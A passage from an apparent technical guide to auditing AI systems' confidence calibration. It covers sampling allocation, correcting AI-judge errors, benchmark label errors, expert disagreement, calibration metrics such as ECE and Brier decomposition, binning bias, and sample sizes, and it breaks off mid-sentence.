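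The auditor then has to decide how to divide the checks among the levels. Equal allocation gives each level the same number, while proportional allocation follows the levels' sizes. A third rule, Neyman allocation, minimizes the variance of the overall estimate by making each level's checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, √(θ<sub>j</sub>(1 − θ<sub>j</sub>)), where θ<sub>j</sub> is the share of true claims in that level. Levels where about half the claims are true get extra checks, because their labels are the hardest to predict. In the example, if the true shares really are 80% and 60%, the rules compare as follows:

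| Allocation of 100 checks | Checks at 90% | Checks at 60% | Typical error of the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 4.7 points |
| Proportional | 80 | 20 | 4.2 points |
| Neyman | 77 | 23 | 4.2 points |

Choi and colleagues tested these rules on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Ten models answered the MMLU-Pro questions and eight answered the MMMU-Pro questions, each stating a probability from 1 to 100 that its answer was right. Since the correct answers were known, the researchers could simulate an audit. They sorted a model's answers into five confidence bands and merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. They then revealed the labels of a random sample, estimated the model's accuracy and compared the estimate with its actual accuracy. They repeated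 this 5,000 times for each rule and each of five sample sizes.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse than that because most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into one or two confidence bands, and it put most of its labels in the others. Proportional allocation did better, and a plain random sample would need about 250 labels to match it.

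The Neyman figure is a best case because the simulation supplied the true spread of labels in each band. An auditor would have to estimate that spread from a pilot sample, for a possible gain of 0.05 points. Proportional allocation is the better default because it needs no pilot.

The models' confidence was useful for sorting even though it was badly miscalibrated. On MMMU-Pro all eight models were overconfident, with gaps ranging from 10.1 points for the best calibrated, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to 59.6 for the worst. Choi and colleagues use the stated confidence only to form groups, never as a probability, so it helps whenever the groups differ in accuracy. If a model's confidence were unrelated to truth, proportional allocation would do about as well as a plain random sample. In earlier experiments by Fogliato and colleagues on image classifiers, sorting by predicted accuracy cut the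 number of labels needed about tenfold on one set of images and did not reduce it on another.

Choi and colleagues estimated accuracy, which is only part of what a calibration audit measures. Their error figures also apply to the overall calibration gap, because the auditor already knows each claim's stated confidence and has to estimate only the share of claims that are true. They don't apply to the gap at each confidence level. If 2% of the claims are at 50% confidence, proportional allocation of 200 checks assigns about four to that level, too few to tell whether half of its claims are true. An auditor who wants to measure the gap at each level should set a minimum number of checks for every level, accept a somewhat larger error in the overall figure, and use the weights to combine the results.

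### Correcting an AI judge

Many auditors use a second AI model, usually called a judge, to label claims as true or false, because it can check thousands at little cost. Judges make mistakes, but an auditor who knows how often they do can correct the total number of claims labeled true.

Let *s* be the share of true claims that the judge accepts, *a* the share of false claims that it accepts, and θ the share of claims that are really true. The judge accepts a fraction *s* of the true claims and a fraction *a* of the false ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

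*q* = *s*θ + *a*(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 60% of a system's claims are true, this judge accepts 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66%. The correction recovers the real figure: (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60.

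Without the correction, the judge's errors distort the calibration results unless 75% of the claims are true, the rate at which its two kinds of error cancel. Below that rate it accepts too many claims, and above it too few. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes some claims with 60% confidence and others with 90%. The judge accepts 66% of the first group and 84% of the second, so the system looks underconfident by 6 points on the first group and overconfident by 6 points on the second.

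The auditor estimates *s* and *a* by having people label some of the claims the judge labelled. Any error in these estimates, or in *q*, grows when the formula divides by *s* − *a*. A 3-point error in *q* becomes a 5-point error in the result when *s* − *a* is 0.6, and a 30-point error when it is 0.1. When *s* − *a* is zero, the judge accepts true and false claims equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from a commercial system, where the judge flagged no defects in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23, so no formula could recover them from the judge's output.

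A judge's accuracy, the share of claims it labels correctly, can hide this weakness. If 90% of claims are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless. A slightly better judge might accept 98% of true claims and 70% of false ones. It labels 91% of claims correctly, but *s* − *a* is only 0.28. Measuring this judge's error rates well enough to use it would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample by hand without the judge.

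Choi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairings per benchmark and about 470,000 judgments. For each pairing, the researchers divided the number of human labels a plain random audit would need by the number needed to correct the judge's errors and reach the same precision. A ratio above 1 means the judge saves human labels. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much weaker model, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45.

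Even these ratios are optimistic. They are calculated as if the judge's calls were free and the auditor could collect the ideal mix of true and false claims for testing the judge, though nobody knows which claims are false until someone has checked them. With the judge's costs included, the best of the six pairings paid off when a human label cost more than about $0.09, and the weakest paid off only when a label cost more than $21.55. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a judge that can look up sources may do better on ordinary factual claims.

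Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Auditors of the strongest models are usually in this position, since they have no stronger model to use as a judge. Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for a stronger one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes add little when they share the same errors.

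The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the claims used to measure them and the claims under audit. In a case study on biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that *s* − *a* for one judge was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could make the better model appear clearly worse.

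Calibration audits have a version of this problem, because a judge may find false claims more convincing when they are stated confidently. Suppose the judge above accepts 30% of false claims overall but 50% of the false claims stated at 90% confidence. If 80% of all claims stated at 90% confidence are true, the judge accepts 82% of the claims at that level. Correcting this figure with the overall 30% rate gives an estimate that 87% are true, 3 points below the stated confidence, when the real gap is 10 points. The auditor should measure the judge's error rates separately at each confidence level, or at least at the high ones.

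A simpler method does not need the two rates. The judge labels every claim, people label a random sample of them, and the auditor corrects the judge's overall acceptance rate by subtracting the difference between the judge's rate and people's rate on the sample. If the judge accepts 84% of all claims, but on the sample it accepts 82% where people accept 75%, the estimate is 84 − 7 = 77%. This works whatever errors the judge makes, provided the sample is drawn at random from the claims under audit. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the human labels come from another set with a different share of true claims, whereas their method still works as long as *s* and *a* stay the same. The difference method is usually the better choice when the auditor can draw the human sample from the claims under audit.

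### When a label is wrong

Human labels and published answer keys also contain errors, which do the most harm when the system's confidence is high. If a system assigns 95% confidence to a true claim that is mislabeled as false, the record looks the same as an overconfident mistake.

Labelling errors can make a perfectly calibrated system seem overconfident. Suppose labellers are wrong 5% of the time, equally often on true and false claims. Among claims at 95% confidence, of which 95% are true, there are 19 true claims to mislabel for every false one. Labellers therefore mark only 90.5% as true, so the system seems overconfident by 4.5 points and the apparent share of false claims almost doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. At 50% confidence, the errors cancel because true and false claims are equally common.

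*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be on a benchmark with many errors. The reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, confirming 668 and correcting 1,143. On items with a corrected question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. Over the full set, the calibration error fell from 45 to 36, so bad items explain some of the measured overconfidence but far from all. Because the reviewers used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign of a bad item, they were probably better at finding errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them.

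Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the same problem on a much easier benchmark. They put 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Software compared the answers with the benchmark's list of accepted ones and marked 86 of DeepSeek's and 88 of Sonnet's correct.

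The researchers then inspected every apparent error by hand. Four of DeepSeek's 14 and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct answers. In some cases the software had rejected a variant of a name, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another, the benchmark listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. These changes removed about a third of each model's apparent errors and raised accuracy by 4.9 points to 90.9% for DeepSeek and by 3.9 points to 91.9% for Sonnet. After the corrections, the expected calibration error of the confidence stated with the answer was 2.9 points for DeepSeek and 4.8 for Sonnet. On this benchmark, correcting the label errors therefore changed measured accuracy by about as much as the remaining calibration error.

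Checking only the claims marked false can raise measured accuracy but never lower it, because an incorrect answer that matches an incorrect key stays marked as correct. Labels that raise no suspicion can also include many errors in total. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method to flag suspect benchmark items and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At those rates, if there were 30 unflagged items for every flagged one, slightly more of the mislabelled or subjective items would be unflagged than flagged. An auditor should recheck a random sample of the claims marked true as well as the claims marked false, and should hide the stated confidence from the people doing the rechecking.

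### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

Meyer and colleagues also audited longer answers. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Without seeing the confidences, Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the 100 claims with the people's Wikipedia articles and labelled each one supported, contradicted or, if the article didn't settle it, insufficient.

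Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers inspected these and changed 15 to supported or insufficient, which left 83 claims supported, 5 contradicted and 12 insufficient. Without the inspection, the audit would have counted 20% of the claims as false instead of 5%. The researchers rechecked only the contradicted claims, so some of the 83 may be false.

The articles settled 88 claims, of which 94% were true. The model's mean confidence in these claims was 91%, so it was underconfident by 3 points. Its confidence averaged 92% for the true claims and 83% for the false ones, but five false claims are too few to show how well its confidence separates the two. The 12 unsettled claims matter more because, if the model's confidence in them was similar, the result for all 100 claims could be anywhere from 4 points underconfident, if all 12 are true, to 8 points overconfident, if all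 12 are false.

AI judges often treat missing evidence as contrary evidence. *LLMpedia*, a project that uses language models to write encyclopedia articles and then checks them, gives its judge a rule, with worked examples, that a claim is refuted only if the evidence states something incompatible with it. According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge without this rule overstates the rate of false claims. In a calibration audit, this error would look like overconfidence about obscure facts.

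A claim can also remain unresolved when there is plenty of evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves the verdict "uncertain" for claims that relevant evidence addresses but doesn't resolve, for instance because studies conflict. An auditor should record these separately from claims that the sources don't address, because a better search may settle a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention but won't settle one on which good studies disagree.

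Checking some claims more thoroughly than others can reintroduce verification bias. If reviewers trace suspicious claims to original documents but accept the rest after a glance at a search result, they will miss errors mainly among the claims that looked fine. This is another reason to choose at random which claims get a thorough search.

### When experts disagree

Two careful people often give the same claim different labels. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on the contents of phones, two independent assessments agreed on 494 of 612 claims, or 81%. For the other 118, the person resolving the dispute recorded a decision before seeing the competing labels or the reasons for them, and so couldn't simply side with the more persuasive labeller.

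High agreement is reassuring only if the labellers worked independently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two further annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage used for the original judgment, so the 94% measures how consistently people interpreted the same passage, not whether they would have found the same one themselves.

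Discussion does not always resolve disagreements between experts. Zhai and colleagues left 689 exam questions marked as uncertain, in some cases because experts could not agree. The usual solution is a majority vote, which can badly distort measured calibration. Suppose that for each of 100 skin photographs, 70% of dermatologists would call the mark benign and 30% malignant. A majority vote labels all 100 benign. A system that assigns a 100% probability to "benign" every time then looks perfectly calibrated, while one that assigns 70% looks underconfident by 30 points, even though 70% matches expert opinion exactly.

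*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial data in which one group of cases had a 70–30 split. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the majority labels reduced its calibration error against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points, but increased its error against the full spread of opinion from 6.3 to 9.6 points. The paper proposes scoring each case against labels drawn at random from the experts' answers, so that a 70–30 split counts as benign 70% of the time.

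That method suits questions where expert opinion is the best available standard, such as whether a comment is offensive. It can mislead where there is a fact to find. If 70% of historians think a bridge opened in 1932, it still either did or didn't, and a construction record could show that the majority is wrong. The same is true of the skin photographs if a biopsy is available. If the fact can't be established, the auditor can report the calibration gap against expert opinion, as long as it isn't presented as a gap against the truth.

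## Computing the calibration error

Suppose an auditor has labelled 1,000 claims from one system, which stated each of them at 60%, 80%, 90% or 99%.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 90% | 300 | 261 | 87% | 3 points |
| 99% | 200 | 184 | 92% | 7 points |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 4.8 points |

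The system is overconfident at every level. Most published audits reduce a table like this to one number, and the faults a reader can see depend on the number the audit uses.

### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The four points here, in percent, are (60, 55), (80, 75), (90, 87) and (99, 92). All four are below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the gap at that confidence level. The points also level off near the top, where the share of true claims rises by only 5 points as stated confidence rises from 90% to 99%.

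A dot for three claims looks the same as a dot for 300, so a good diagram also has bars showing the number of claims at each confidence level. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

### Three summary numbers

The mean stated confidence is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.828. The share of true claims is 0.780, so the overall calibration gap is 0.048.

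The expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap. If level *j* holds a share *w<sub>j</sub>* of the claims in the audit population, with stated confidence *c<sub>j</sub>* and a share θ<sub>j</sub> of true claims, then

ECE = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* |*c<sub>j</sub>* − θ<sub>j</sub>|.

Here that is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.048.

The ECE equals the overall gap only because the system errs in the same direction at every confidence level. If 65% of the claims made with 60% confidence had been true, the ECE would still be 0.048, but the overall gap would fall to 0.028 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The same kind of cancellation hid the Canadian intelligence analysts' errors in their overall average.

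The Brier score is the average squared error over all the claims. A true claim at 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The scores for all 1,000 claims add up to 156.9, so the Brier score is about 0.157. This figure doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also depends on what share of the claims are true and how well the system's confidence levels separate true claims from false ones.

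### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. With θ as the overall share of true claims,

Brier score = θ(1 − θ) − Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*(θ<sub>j</sub> − θ)² + Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*(*c<sub>j</sub>* − θ<sub>j</sub>)².

For the table, this gives 0.1716 − 0.0172 + 0.0025 = 0.1569.

The uncertainty term is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. It depends only on the share of claims that are true, and it equals the Brier score of a system that gives every claim a 78% probability. It is largest when half the claims are true and zero when all or none are.

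The 0.0172 is resolution, which measures informativeness by how much the share of true claims differs between confidence levels. Resolution lowers the score, and more than half of it comes from the 60% claims, which are true much less often than average. The 80% claims add almost nothing because 75% of them are true, close to the overall 78%.

The 0.0025 is miscalibration, the average squared gap. If the system replaced its four numbers with 55%, 75%, 87% and 92%, this part would be zero and the score would fall to 0.1544.

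A system can have good resolution and still score worse than a constant forecast of the overall frequency until someone corrects its probabilities. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, applied their own version of the decomposition to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger. The raw forecasts from a leading European weather model had a resolution of 0.044, better than the 0.032 of a reference forecast based on past weather. But their miscalibration was 0.066, so their Brier score was 0.266, worse than both the reference forecast's 0.234 and the 0.244 for stating the overall frequency of rain every day.

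The opposite fault is harder to notice in an ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three measures of confidence on the same 842 questions: the model's stated confidence, a reading of its internal activity, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Language models had answered 28% of the questions correctly. With ten bins, the ECE was 0.033 for stated confidence, 0.034 for the internal reading and about 0.07 for agreement. The Brier scores reversed this ranking, at 0.171, 0.152 and 0.147 respectively. Stated confidence, after adjustment for calibration, stayed close to the overall success rate and in nine of the ten test conditions never rose above 50%. That kept its calibration error low, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

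Unlike the ECE, the Brier score protects against this tactic. Brier designed it so that forecasters had no reason to state anything but what they believed, and statisticians call such a score proper. The ECE isn't proper, since stating 78% for every claim in the table would reduce it to zero.

But Brier scores from different sets of claims are not comparable, because the uncertainty term changes with the set. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the older model Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 0.42, but almost its best Brier score outside English, at 0.196. It got most of the Chinese questions wrong, which made the outcomes easy to predict and the uncertainty term small. An ECE of 0.42 adds at least 0.42² = 0.176 to the Brier score, so miscalibration made up nearly all of it.

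### The failures at 99%

If a system is well calibrated, 1% of the claims it makes with 99% confidence are false. In the table, 16 of the 200 claims at that level are false, eight times the expected two, yet the level adds only 0.014 to the ECE. The 80% level adds slightly more, 0.015, although it has only 1.25 times the expected number of false claims.

The ECE is measured in percentage points, so a step from 1% to 8% counts as only 7 points, however much it matters to someone who relied on the claim. Squaring the gaps helps a little, raising the 99% level's share from 29% of the ECE to 39% of the miscalibration term in the Brier score.

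The logarithmic score, another proper score, is very different at the top of the scale. Its penalty is −ln *c* for a true claim and −ln(1 − *c*) for a false one, so the penalty for a false claim is 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Its miscalibration term for the table is 0.0244, and 81% of that comes from the 99% level. One false claim at 100% makes the score infinite, so an auditor who uses it has to decide beforehand how to treat "100%", for instance by reading it as 99.5%. The result can depend heavily on that decision.

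### How grouping changes the ECE

The table needs no grouping because the system used only four confidence levels. Token probabilities and many other measures of confidence can take any value, so hardly any two claims have the same confidence. Auditors usually sort such claims into bins, most often 10 or 15 of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true.

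Errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose 279 of the 300 claims at 90% had been true, or 93%, making the system underconfident by 3 points at that level. Computed level by level, the ECE is still 0.048. But if the auditor uses ten equal bins and each bin includes its lower edge, the 90% claims fall in the same bin as the 99% claims. That bin has a mean confidence of 93.6% and a true share of 92.6%, a gap of one point, and the ECE drops to 0.030. If each bin includes its upper edge instead, the two levels fall in separate bins and the ECE returns to 0.048. Few papers report which edge their bins include.

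Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can underestimate the calibration error by nearly as much as is possible. When confidences vary continuously, any set of bins can give a binned error of zero for some pattern of outcomes whose true error is at least 0.49. They also found the effect in practice with an image classifier, whose measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

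The ECE without bins has a different defect, which is that a small change in confidence can change it greatly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two cases. In both, a system makes two claims equally often, one always false and the other always true. If it gives both 50%, it is perfectly calibrated. If it gives the false one 49% and the true one 51%, it is slightly more informative, but its ECE jumps to 0.49, because every claim at 49% is false and every claim at 51% is true. With binning, the result depends on where the bin edges fall. Ten equal bins have an edge at 50%, which separates the claims and gives 0.49, while eleven equal bins put both claims in the middle bin and give zero.

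For language models, the choice of bins usually changes the result less. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputed one model's average ECE under five grouping rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Two corrected versions of the model's confidence kept the same ranks under every rule. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a broad knowledge test changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Changes of this size are tolerable when the error is large, but they matter more when two systems have similar errors. In the comparison of three confidence measures, stated confidence led the internal reading by 0.013 with 15 bins and by 0.001 with 10.

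### Why small samples look miscalibrated

Even a perfectly calibrated system usually won't get exactly 80% of a finite batch of claims right when it makes each with 80% confidence. The ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so chance can only raise this system's measured ECE above its true value of zero.

If a perfectly calibrated system makes 200 claims, all with confidence close to 80%, and we sort them into ten bins of 20, the share of true claims in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089. The average distance from the expected value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the ECE is about 0.07. With 2,000 claims, or 200 per bin, it is about 0.02. With 200 claims, the ECE also changes with the number of bins, from about 0.05 with five bins to 0.10 with twenty.

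Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, ran this kind of test with realistic confidences. They took the distribution of confidences from an image classifier, simulated outcomes that matched those confidences perfectly, and drew a million samples of 200. The standard 15-bin ECE was consistently and substantially above zero, although the true error was zero. They also found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it most distorts comparisons between well-calibrated systems.

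An auditor therefore has to compare an ECE with what chance alone would produce. A perfectly calibrated system that made the same 1,000 statements in the table would have an ECE of about 0.016 on average. The observed 0.048 is three times that, whereas chance could easily explain an ECE of 0.02.

Wide bins can make the calibration error look too small because opposite errors cancel within them, while narrow bins can make it look too large by adding chance error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which the auditor doesn't know.

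### Subtracting the bias

For squared gaps, an auditor can estimate the bias and take it away. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology that replaces each level's squared gap with

(*c<sub>j</sub>* − θ<sub>j</sub>)² − θ<sub>j</sub>(1 − θ<sub>j</sub>) / (*n<sub>j</sub>* − 1),

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the observed share of true claims and *n<sub>j</sub>* the number of claims checked. Suppose 14 of 20 claims at 80% are true. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.21 / 19 = 0.0111, which leaves −0.0011. A gap of ten points in 20 claims is about what chance produces. In the table of 1,000 claims, the correction lowers the miscalibration term from 0.0025 to 0.0019, so about a quarter of it was probably noise. The typical gap, its square root, falls from 5.0 points to 4.3.

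The ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new outcomes around the observed share in each bin, measure the average rise in the ECE, and subtract it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that either correction can produce a slightly negative error. Rounding such a value up to zero brings back some of the bias, especially if the auditor later averages over several sets.

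Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins. The auditor sorts the claims by confidence and splits them into two bins with equal numbers of claims, then three, then four, and stops just before the share of true claims would fall from one bin to the next. A higher-confidence bin should have a larger share of true claims, so a dip is probably noise. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, this method had the least bias when the classifiers were realistically miscalibrated, and the subtraction method did better when calibration was perfect. Both methods did better than the standard ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the method for language models.

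Neither repair deals with cancellation. Claims in the same bin can still be wrong in opposite directions, so that their errors offset each other, and no correction for chance will reveal those errors.

### Smoothing, pooling and distance

Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE avoids bin edges. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the difference between outcome and stated confidence over nearby claims, with closer claims weighted more heavily according to a bell curve. It then sums the absolute values of these averages across the scale, giving more weight to regions with more claims. A wider curve smooths more and gives a lower error. The width is set to the one value that equals the resulting error, so the auditor has nothing to tune.

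When the false claim gets 49% confidence and the true claim gets 51%, SmoothECE is about 0.06, compared with an ECE of 0.49. It shrinks towards zero as the two confidences approach 50%. SmoothECE removes the ECE's jumps and its dependence on bin edges. However, errors in opposite directions at similar confidences still partly cancel, and a finite sample from a calibrated system gives a value above zero.

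Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the same 86 rain forecasts, after statistical processing, yield drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. To avoid this, their method, CORP, starts with each distinct confidence as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower share of true claims than the group with the next lower confidence, CORP merges the two, and it repeats this until the share never falls as confidence rises. If only 168 of the 200 claims at 99% had been true, their share would be 84%, below the 87% at the 90% level, so CORP would merge the two levels and plot both at 429 / 500 = 85.8%. In the original table the shares already rise with confidence, so CORP leaves the four points unchanged and its decomposition of the Brier score is the same as Murphy's.

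CORP also draws a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated system's points would stray by chance. CORP's weakness is that it assumes claims made with higher confidence are never less likely to be true. If a system's 99% claims really are less reliable than its 90% claims, users need to know, but the merged value of 85.8% hides the difference. An auditor should therefore also check the unmerged shares.

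Błasiok and colleagues treat all these measures as approximations of the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the stated confidences that would make the system perfectly calibrated. For the claims at 49% and 51%, moving both to 50% is enough, so the distance is 0.01, which matches the intuition that the system is almost calibrated. The ECE can never be smaller than the distance, so a system with a low true ECE must be close to calibrated, but a system that is close to calibrated can still have a high one.

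*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient method for every case. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast way to compute the smooth calibration error, which stays within a constant factor of a slightly weaker version of the distance. For people who want to keep their bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest shifting all the edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting error, which gives an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins this adds 0.10, twice the error in the table, so the bound is useful only with narrow bins and very many claims.

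The choice of measure makes no difference for the table. Any calibrated set of confidences would have to average 78%, and the system's average is 82.8%, so the distance from calibration is at least 0.048. Moving each confidence level to its observed share gives a distance of exactly 0.048. SmoothECE is also 0.048, because the gaps all have the same sign and none cancel. The measures can differ when a system is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

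### When a system uses only a few round numbers

Most of these difficulties arise because confidences can take any value, but language models that state their confidence rarely use many. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used eight different numbers, and more than half the time it gave 95%. Across four sets of questions, its five most common values covered 92% of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, behaved similarly. In *Rescaling confidence*, GPT-5.2 mostly gave 90, 95 or 100.

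Błasiok and Nakkiran say that when a forecaster uses a small set of probabilities, treating each one as its own bin is reasonable. An auditor of stated confidences should do the same. Claims at 90% and 95% then never share a bin, the choice of bin edges no longer affects the result, and readers can look up the exact confidence the system gave them. The estimate is still biased upward, and levels with few claims are still difficult to assess. If the system said 65% only four times, the auditor can merge those claims with the nearest level, using a minimum bin size set beforehand.

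Bins with equal numbers of claims work well for continuous confidences but badly for round numbers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a formula that gives 11 such bins for 1,000 claims. Applied to the table, it would split the 300 claims at 90% across four or more bins of about 91 claims each, based only on their order in the file. The extra bins would add chance error without adding information.

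Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer numbers out of a model by weighting each digit it might have written by its token probability, which turned the eight values for film reviews into 630. The average ECE over the four sets barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, though the new numbers were somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They are useful to software that has to set a threshold, but they can't replace the stated confidence in an audit of what people were told, because a person who reads "95%" never sees them.

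### What to report

The most useful result is the signed gap at each level, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. For the 1,000 claims, assuming they are independent, the 95% intervals are:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | +5.0 | −1.7 to +11.9 |
| 80% | 300 | +5.0 | +0.4 to +10.2 |
| 90% | 300 | +3.0 | −0.3 to +7.3 |
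| 99% | 200 | +7.0 | +4.0 to +11.6 |
| All | 1,000 | +4.8 | +2.4 to +7.2 |

A user can tell which way to adjust from the sign of the gap but not from the ECE of 0.048, because a system that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same ECE. The intervals show that the evidence of miscalibration is strongest at 99%, which looked unimportant from the ECE. At 60% and 90%, the system might be calibrated. Even an accurately measured gap at one level is an average, so it can hide differences between claims at that level.

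The report should also give a proper score and its components. Here the Brier score is 0.157, which is 0.172 (uncertainty) minus 0.017 (resolution) plus 0.003 (miscalibration). The auditor can use the resolution term to detect a system that became calibrated by giving every claim the same number. If readers expect an ECE, the auditor can add it alongside the 0.016 that a calibrated system would have scored on the same claims.

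Before seeing any labels, the auditor should write down the grouping rule, including which edge each bin contains, the smallest level allowed and what happens to claims at 100%. In the example where the 90% claims were underconfident, the choice of edge alone moved the ECE between 0.030 and 0.048, and an auditor who had already seen both figures could easily justify either.

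## How many claims an audit needs

The auditor should decide how many claims to check before seeing any labels. A few dozen are enough to expose gross overconfidence, but finding rare errors among near-certain claims can take thousands.

### One confidence level

Suppose a system makes many independent claims at one confidence level and a share θ of them is true. If an auditor checks *n* of them at random, the share found true has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. To estimate θ within a margin *m*, the auditor therefore needs

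*n* = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / *m*².

For an accuracy near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, an audit needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 claims. A margin of 2 points requires 1,537, because the number of claims is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The auditor doesn't know the accuracy θ in advance, but can use the stated confidence as a guess or assume the worst case of 50%, which requires 385 claims for a margin of 5 points.

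This formula is good enough for planning, but intervals computed the same way from a small sample can be badly wrong. If all 20 claims checked at 95% confidence are true, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p* has the limits

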